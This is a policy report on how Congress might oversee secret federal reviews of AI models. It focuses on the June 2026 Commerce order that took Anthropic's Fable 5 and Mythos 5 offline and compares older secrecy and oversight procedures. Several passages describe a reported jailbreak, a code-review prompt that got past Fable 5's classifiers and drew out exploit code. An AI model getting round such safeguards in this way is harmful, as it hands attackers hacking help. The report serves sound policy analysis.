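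Senator Wyden, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, could only hint in public at how the government had interpreted the PATRIOT Act. In May 2011 he told the Senate that when Americans learned of the interpretation, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". The Senate renewed the surveillance power by 72 votes to 23. In March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in an open hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper answered, and then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false but couldn't say so publicly. Clapper apologized after Edward Snowden's leak that June.

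The warnings did not change the law, but they achieved more than the votes suggest. Wyden had alerted outsiders to the secret interpretation, and in October 2011 the *New York Times*, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation all sued for records about it. Officials released the FISA court's 2009 rulings in the Foundation's case, though only after the leak. In private, Wyden and Senator Mark Udall also pressed the NSA for evidence that its bulk collection of email records was useful. The agency ended that program in 2011, officially for operational and resource reasons.

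A committee like the one on atomic energy would probably not have stopped the phone program, since the intelligence committees' leaders knew about and supported it. A report like the Pentagon's would probably not have helped much either, because a list of costs and milestones need not reveal how lawyers have stretched the word "relevant". Informed legislators needed permission to tell voters how the government interpreted the law more than they needed further facts about phone records.

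### The senators' letter of August 2026

On August 4, 2026, the day White House staff went over the AI review framework with companies, five Democratic senators released a letter asking for the administration's standards. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand led the letter, and the other signers were Adam Schiff, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

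The signed letter, posted by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), went to the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, and the White House's science and cyber directors. It contains nine requests. The senators wanted to know:

- how officials decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and when they lift a restriction;
- which laws they rely on, and which officials make the decision;
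- whether outside experts can take part in the benchmarking;
- how a company can see the case against it, answer with technical evidence and appeal;
- how officials record the changes they ask a company to make, including informal requests backed by the threat of export controls.

They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also argued that the executive branch must keep Congress fully informed when using powers Congress delegated to it, such as export controls.

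No answer to Warner's open letter seems to have become public. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators were still pressing the administration in October, this time about the industry's influence on the framework. As vice chair, Warner may have learned more in classified briefings, but he would have had less reason to write an open letter if he had received good answers there. The letter's six recipients also did not include the NSA's director, who decides which models are covered.

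Some Republicans share the concern about the review. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, pressed the White House for more AI oversight in September (Gold 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Senator Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, signed a letter asking for a comprehensive approach to AI safety (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

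The five senators could only ask, because committee chairs normally control hearings and subpoenas, and Republicans held the chairs. Trump's order also did not require officials to volunteer information. The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks in the order, and none is a report to Congress.

Export control law already gives the minority a stronger tool. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department must give a committee with jurisdiction any information it has obtained under the export regulations if the committee's chair or senior minority member asks. Senator Elizabeth Warren used this power in July 2026 to demand records on AI chips, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). The same kind of request could cover the department's June letter to Anthropic, but not the NSA's test results unless Commerce had a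 copy.

### Which committees should oversee the AI review?

Several committees could each claim part of the review.

| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's tests, threshold and findings | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services |
| Export-control letters | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| The federal AI testing center | Commerce | Science |
| The National Cyber Director | Homeland Security | Oversight; Homeland Security |

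The split between committees matters when officials use an export-control letter to restrict a company's model because of an NSA test. The Banking Committee can demand the file on the letter but may not see the test. The Intelligence Committee, which can see the test, doesn't write export law.

Congress could merge these jobs in one joint committee, as the 9/11 Commission suggested for intelligence in 2004. The Senate changed its committees that year without adopting the idea. A joint committee for AI would be simpler for officials and could build expertise, but it would also be easier for the industry to win over. The Congressional Research Service says the atomic committee owed some of its power to other members' lack of interest, but few legislators are indifferent to AI. It seems better to keep several committees and give them all the same file.

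They would also need people who can understand it. Rockefeller's problem in 2003 would be worse with a model's test logs than with a phone database. A shared group of about a dozen would probably be enough, including people who have built hacking tests, a statistician and lawyers who know export controls. The group should answer questions from both parties, and each member of Congress who receives a secret notice should be able to consult it. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995.

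Many of the best candidates would come from the AI companies, and some would hope to return. Given the atomic committee's experience, Congress should at least bar them from working for a reviewed company for a year or two after they leave.

Congress would need explicit access to test logs. NPEC, a nonproliferation policy group, notes that the executive branch doesn't routinely give Congress certain kinds of intelligence, including raw reports that analysts have not yet evaluated. The NSA might put test logs in the same category.

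### What should officials have to report?

A notification law for AI could borrow from all three arrangements, with shorter deadlines:

1. **Trigger.** Officials report every finding that a model is covered, every change to the threshold and every restriction. They also report any request that a company delay a model or pause research, even if the company agrees. Without that clause, the law would miss the NSA's request this year that companies pause their cryptography research.
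2. **Timing.** Notice of a restriction or request arrives within three days. A new threshold waits 30 days, like a new special access program, unless officials explain in writing why it can't.
3. **Contents.** The notice gives the legal authority, the threshold, the scores, the company's response, the end date and the reason a milder step would not work.
4. **Recipients.** All members of the intelligence committees receive it, along with the committees responsible for the law that officials used. If the president limits a notice to the leaders, it goes to everyone else within 30 days, because after 180 days the model may be obsolete.
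5. **Publication.** Officials publish the number of notices every quarter and any new interpretation of the law within 30 days.

The law should also let any member who receives a notice tell the public that it exists and name the law that officials cited. Both chambers have procedures for publishing classified information over a president's objection, but they are a poor substitute. The House committee used its procedure in 2018 to release the Republicans' memo on the Carter Page wiretaps, with President Trump's approval. The majority controlled the vote, and the Democrats had to wait three weeks to publish their answer. If part of the notice were written for the public from the start, its release would not depend on which party controlled the committee.

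Officials might not notify Congress, as happened in 1986. Congress could forbid agencies to spend money enforcing any restriction they had not reported, and let the restricted company raise the missing notice in court. Then the company, which always knows about the restriction, would have a reason to check whether Congress had been told.

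## How would the June 2026 order against two AI models have gone under the older rules?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models by private letter, and it lifted the restriction 18 days later. Officials did not have to show their evidence to a judge or to the other departments that normally review exports. The case is well documented for a secret decision, because the company talked about it and the letter soon leaked. We can therefore apply the older procedures to the same facts and see what each would have changed.

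### From release to recall and back

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. US officials helped test these safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

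Researchers at Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. An administration official told Axios that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the models, without success. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12.

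The order required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world and "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Lutnick may have intended this. In a reporter's note reposted as Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, he answers "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns him that the ban will take the model off the market.

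Company engineers and officials then met almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and on June 16 Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. On June 26 Lutnick sent another letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organizations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the list covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

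Anthropic's concessions included a new classifier that, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to expand government testers' early access to future models, provide computing power for government research, and warn promptly of serious jailbreaks. Some of this work had begun before June, so the letter may not have caused all of it. Outsiders can't tell which promises officials asked for, and nobody outside the talks judged whether the promises were fair conditions for lifting an export control.

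### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Officials don't appear to have published their assessment, but several people on the government's side have described the danger. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The official who spoke to Axios said the technology had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks added that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

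Anthropic's own claims support part of this case. The company says Mythos 5 is better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model with filters. If someone could get past a filter within three days of launch, officials could reasonably fear that someone else would soon find a broader way around the filters.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and at least eight could write the same demonstration code, including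 Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Testers had also spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock hacking abilities broadly. Anthropic accepts that somebody will probably find one eventually. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost nothing.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence about Amazon's report but weaker evidence about Fable 5. If a small, cheap model can write the same code, the report did not reveal a new danger. But another bypass of Fable 5 could be much more harmful, since the abilities behind the filter are much greater. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and had a large interest in the result.

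According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center tested its old and new classifiers and agreed that these safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is harder to see why the department needed an emergency order.

It is also unclear how long Anthropic had to respond. Sacks and the official who spoke to Axios both describe requests that the company turned down. Reuters' source says the administration contacted the company on Friday, the day of the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had only hours to decide.

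Some people suspected that the June letter stemmed from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. But two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited its new models to vetted partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. The letter also came from a different department, and there is no public proof that the dispute caused it.

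### A letter that skips the usual steps

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which civilian goods and technologies need a license to leave the country. The department can publish a rule for everyone, or it can send an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a license, effective immediately. Officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a broader public restriction often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The article describes the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented.

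Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power that Commerce had never used, according to an expert who spoke to Reuters. A regulation also lets officials require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That is an odd basis for a worldwide ban, because the regulation does not address customers in Canada, for example.

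It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, without seeing the code or the weights. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that legislators thought the law didn't already cover it.

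Officials could answer that rivals can copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though people can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as those that help an attacker, might themselves count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a total ban only if Anthropic's filters didn't work. The government has a stronger case for controlling the weights, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control limited to weights would have left Fable 5 on sale.

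Anthropic could not easily have tested these arguments in court. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 law from the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes agencies consult the public on new rules and lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their authority, but judges seldom accept the argument about authority.

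Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada and ran its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to throw out the order, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) and Mayer Brown. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to rule on. The same argument defeated the Damnjanovics' challenge to their patent secrecy order.

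Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what a company loses under the exemption. There, the government had to give the court an administrative record, the documents on which officials based their decision. "The record is slim," the judge wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The ruling came about six months after the blacklisting, although the judge had temporarily blocked the measures much earlier. A separate, narrower case is still pending in a Washington appeals court, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

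Fewer officials had to approve the ban on Anthropic's models than can review a license for a single shipment. When a company applies for an export license, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters don't need those departments' formal approval, and that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through that review. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, which was the job of another part of the department. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

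Kessler also said companies now know that his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the path in Trump's executive order. His statement supports the critics who doubt that the review is voluntary.

### The same facts under three older procedures

Suppose Congress had extended the older procedures to AI models before June 2026, and everything else had happened as it did. Officials received Amazon's report and wanted both models off by Friday evening.

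| Procedure | Who sees the evidence | What the company can do | What the public gets | Delay before the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual letter | Commerce and other officials; Anthropic, at first only orally | Negotiate in private | The company's statements and a leaked letter | None |
| Patent secrecy order | Defense agencies, before the order | Petition, then appeal to the commerce secretary; claim payment | A yearly count | Hours or days |
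| FISA-style application with an amicus | A judge, court staff and the amicus, by June 19 | Contest the order through cleared lawyers | A redacted opinion, perhaps in December | None in an emergency |
| Notice to Congress and an inspector general's review | Committees within days; the inspector general over the following months | Brief legislators; complain to the inspector general | An audit report in 2027 or later | None |

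### A patent secrecy order

Under the Invention Secrecy Act, Commerce could not have acted alone. It would have shown Amazon's report to the defense agencies, and the head of one of them would have had to conclude that leaving the models available was detrimental to national security. Each official who read the report would have signed a dated record, showing who had seen the evidence by 5:21 p.m. on June 12, which Kessler's testimony left unclear. But one of those agencies would have been the Defense Department, which was defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in court. If its head had been the one to reach that conclusion, the requirement would have given the company little extra protection.

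Under the patent secrecy rules, Anthropic could have petitioned against the order on the grounds that the ability was already widely available, as an inventor can when an idea is already in print, and offered its tests of the weaker models as proof. But the agency that wanted the order would have decided the petition, and any appeal would have gone to Lutnick, who had signed the letter.

The order would have expired on June 12, 2027 unless the agency renewed it. An expiry date is better in principle than "until further notice", but it might have kept the models off the market longer. Officials with a year before the deadline and a long habit of renewing orders would have had less reason to settle within 18 days.

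Anthropic could also have claimed payment. Its annualized revenue in May was more than $47 billion, or about $129 million a day (Legis1, 2026). Its older models stayed on sale, so it probably lost only a small part of that. If it lost 1 percent, the loss over 18 days would be about $23 million, more than 350 times what the Damnjanovics received. A claim of that size might have persuaded officials to settle quickly.

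The public would have known less. Lutnick's letter was private, but it does not seem to have stopped Anthropic from speaking, and the company published its account that same night. Under a secrecy order, a post explaining what the jailbreak did might have been a crime. Customers would have lost access to two models without a full explanation.

### An application to a secret court

In an emergency, the attorney general can start a wiretap immediately but must apply to the FISA court within seven days. Under a similar rule for AI, the models would still have gone offline on June 12, and a judge would have had the government's evidence by June 19.

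Officials would have had to settle on a justification in the application. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, while other officials told reporters about a jailbreak. Someone would have had to swear to facts connecting the two, with evidence that a military service in one of the listed countries was likely to use the jailbreak and would gain something it could not get from a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7.

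Whether remote use is an export is plainly a new and significant legal question, so the judge would have had good reason to appoint an amicus, who might have asked:

- Why does a rule about certain countries justify a ban on foreigners everywhere?
- Commerce has told companies three times that remote use of cloud software is not an export, so what changed?
- Would it be enough to block the behavior that Amazon reported, as the new classifier later did?
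- Why are other models that write the same code still on sale?

A neutral technical expert could have answered much of the last question within days by running Amazon's prompts on the other models. The expert would have needed Amazon's report but probably nothing classified.

Like Yahoo in 2007, Anthropic could have contested the order through its lawyers, though perhaps without seeing all the evidence. The court would also have needed the company there, because a judge looking for a narrower order would have had to ask whether Anthropic could train a better classifier, how soon, and what that classifier would block by mistake. An amicus could not have answered those questions in place of the company's engineers.

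Even a quick court would probably have ruled around the end of June, when Commerce lifted the controls, so customers might not have regained Fable 5 any sooner. The main benefit would have been a ruling on whether the 2018 law covers remote use, which every other American developer needs to know. If the judge had ruled on June 26, the government would have had until December 23 to review the opinion for release. Officials might also have lifted the controls sooner to avoid an unfavorable ruling, which would have helped Anthropic but left other developers without that answer.

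### Notice to Congress and an inspector general

On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They relied on public accounts and conversations with experts, and first asked him to confirm that the order was an is-informed letter. They also asked which tests officials had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and what would persuade him to lift the order. Other questions covered when officials had first raised their concerns with the company and whether it had a chance to fix the problem. They requested a reply by June 26 and offered a classified discussion.

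A law that required notice could have given the committees those answers without anyone having to ask. Its usefulness would have depended on the deadline. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for special access programs would have delayed the order until mid-July. Under the covert action rules, the president could have told only the Gang of Eight and waited until December 9 to tell the rest of the intelligence committees. A three-day deadline would have informed the committees by June 15, while Anthropic's engineers were still arguing with officials about the evidence.

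Legislators could not have lifted the order themselves, and Anthropic would have had no right to a hearing. But legislators could have compared the department's file with the company's account and asked the testing center for its own view. Officials who expected those questions might have prepared a better file before sending the letter.

The Commerce Department's inspector general would have reviewed the order later. The first review of national security letters took about a year and the Carter Page review about 20 months, so a review that began in June 2026 might end between mid-2027 and early 2028. That would be too late to help Fable 5's customers, but the inspector general could use dated records that neither side has published. Those records might show whether anyone had evaluated the jailbreak before Lutnick signed the letter, whether officials ran the same test on other companies'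 models, who had approved the release of Fable 5, and what changed in three days.

If Amazon's chief executive did take his concerns to the White House, the inspector general probably could not have obtained the records of that conversation. Anthropic could have submitted a complaint with its test results, but even a finding in its favor would have been only a recommendation.

### What the bills in Congress would require

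In July the Congressional Research Service gave legislators three options for responding to the government's disputes with Anthropic, according to MeriTalk (2026). They could increase their oversight, pass new laws or wait for the courts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

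| Bill | Who tests the models | How officials could stop one | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous and issue emergency halts | Discussion draft with Democratic and Republican sponsors |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers would need approval before release | Introduced by Senator Schiff |
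| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | In the July version, the secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Revised by Representative Trahan, without its original Republican lead sponsor |

Testing before release would not have prevented the June dispute. Officials had already tested Fable 5's safeguards and reportedly approved the release before the jailbreak surfaced. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills are therefore the closest equivalent to Lutnick's letter.

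The FRONTIER Act, proposed on July 23, has a public standard for using that power (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its text defines a catastrophic risk as one where the model is likely to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the risk must also be imminent. If Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly, the few minor flaws involved would fall far short of this standard. To meet it, officials would have had to show that someone was about to unlock much more of what Mythos 5 can do.

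The independent organizations in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills could perform some of the functions of a neutral court expert. One that had already examined Fable 5 could have repeated Amazon's test in June and told both sides what it found. SAFE's government evaluators would know the model at least as well, but they would work for the department that issued the order.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary might be able to stop a model before anyone had written the standards it was supposed to meet, which is roughly what happened in June. The outline that its sponsors, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, presented in November would give the secretary the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,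 2026).

Hashim and colleagues mention no judge, amicus, expiry date for emergency orders or notice to Congress in their comparison of the three bills. A short comparison could easily leave out such clauses, but these steps would have made the most difference in June.

Other legislators have made proposals of their own:

- In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models, require AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
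- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed that month for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).
- In October Senator Maria Cantwell published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).
- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have Commerce's testing center track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

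Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

The Remote Access Security Act is further along than any of these, since the House has already passed it. It would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled technology, which would remove one of the best legal arguments against the June letter. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both say the act would widen Commerce's power, and neither mentions a new check on how officials would use it.
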